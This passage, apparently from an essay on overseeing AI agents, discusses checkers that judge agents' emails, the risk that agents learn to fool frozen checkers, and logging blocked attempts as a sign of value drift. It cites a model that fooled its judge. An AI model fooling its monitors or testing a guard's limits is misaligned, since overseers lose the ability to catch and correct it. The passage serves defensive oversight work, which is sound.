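A fixed program can't drift this way, but it can't reliably judge whether an email is misleading. A checker that makes this judgment needs some standard of honesty, which the operator again has to keep from drifting. The operator could freeze the checkers while the working agents keep learning, but the workers might then learn to fool the checkers, as Kenton and colleagues' model did with its judge. People would therefore still have to review and replace the checkers from time to time.

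Even where containment works, operators should record the attempts it blocks as well as the violations that get through. If a guard stops prohibited attempts in 2% of runs one month and in 13% of runs on similar work a few months later, the agents' values may have drifted even though no violation has occurred. Those agents could do a lot of harm if the guard failed, or if the operator moved them to a job without one.
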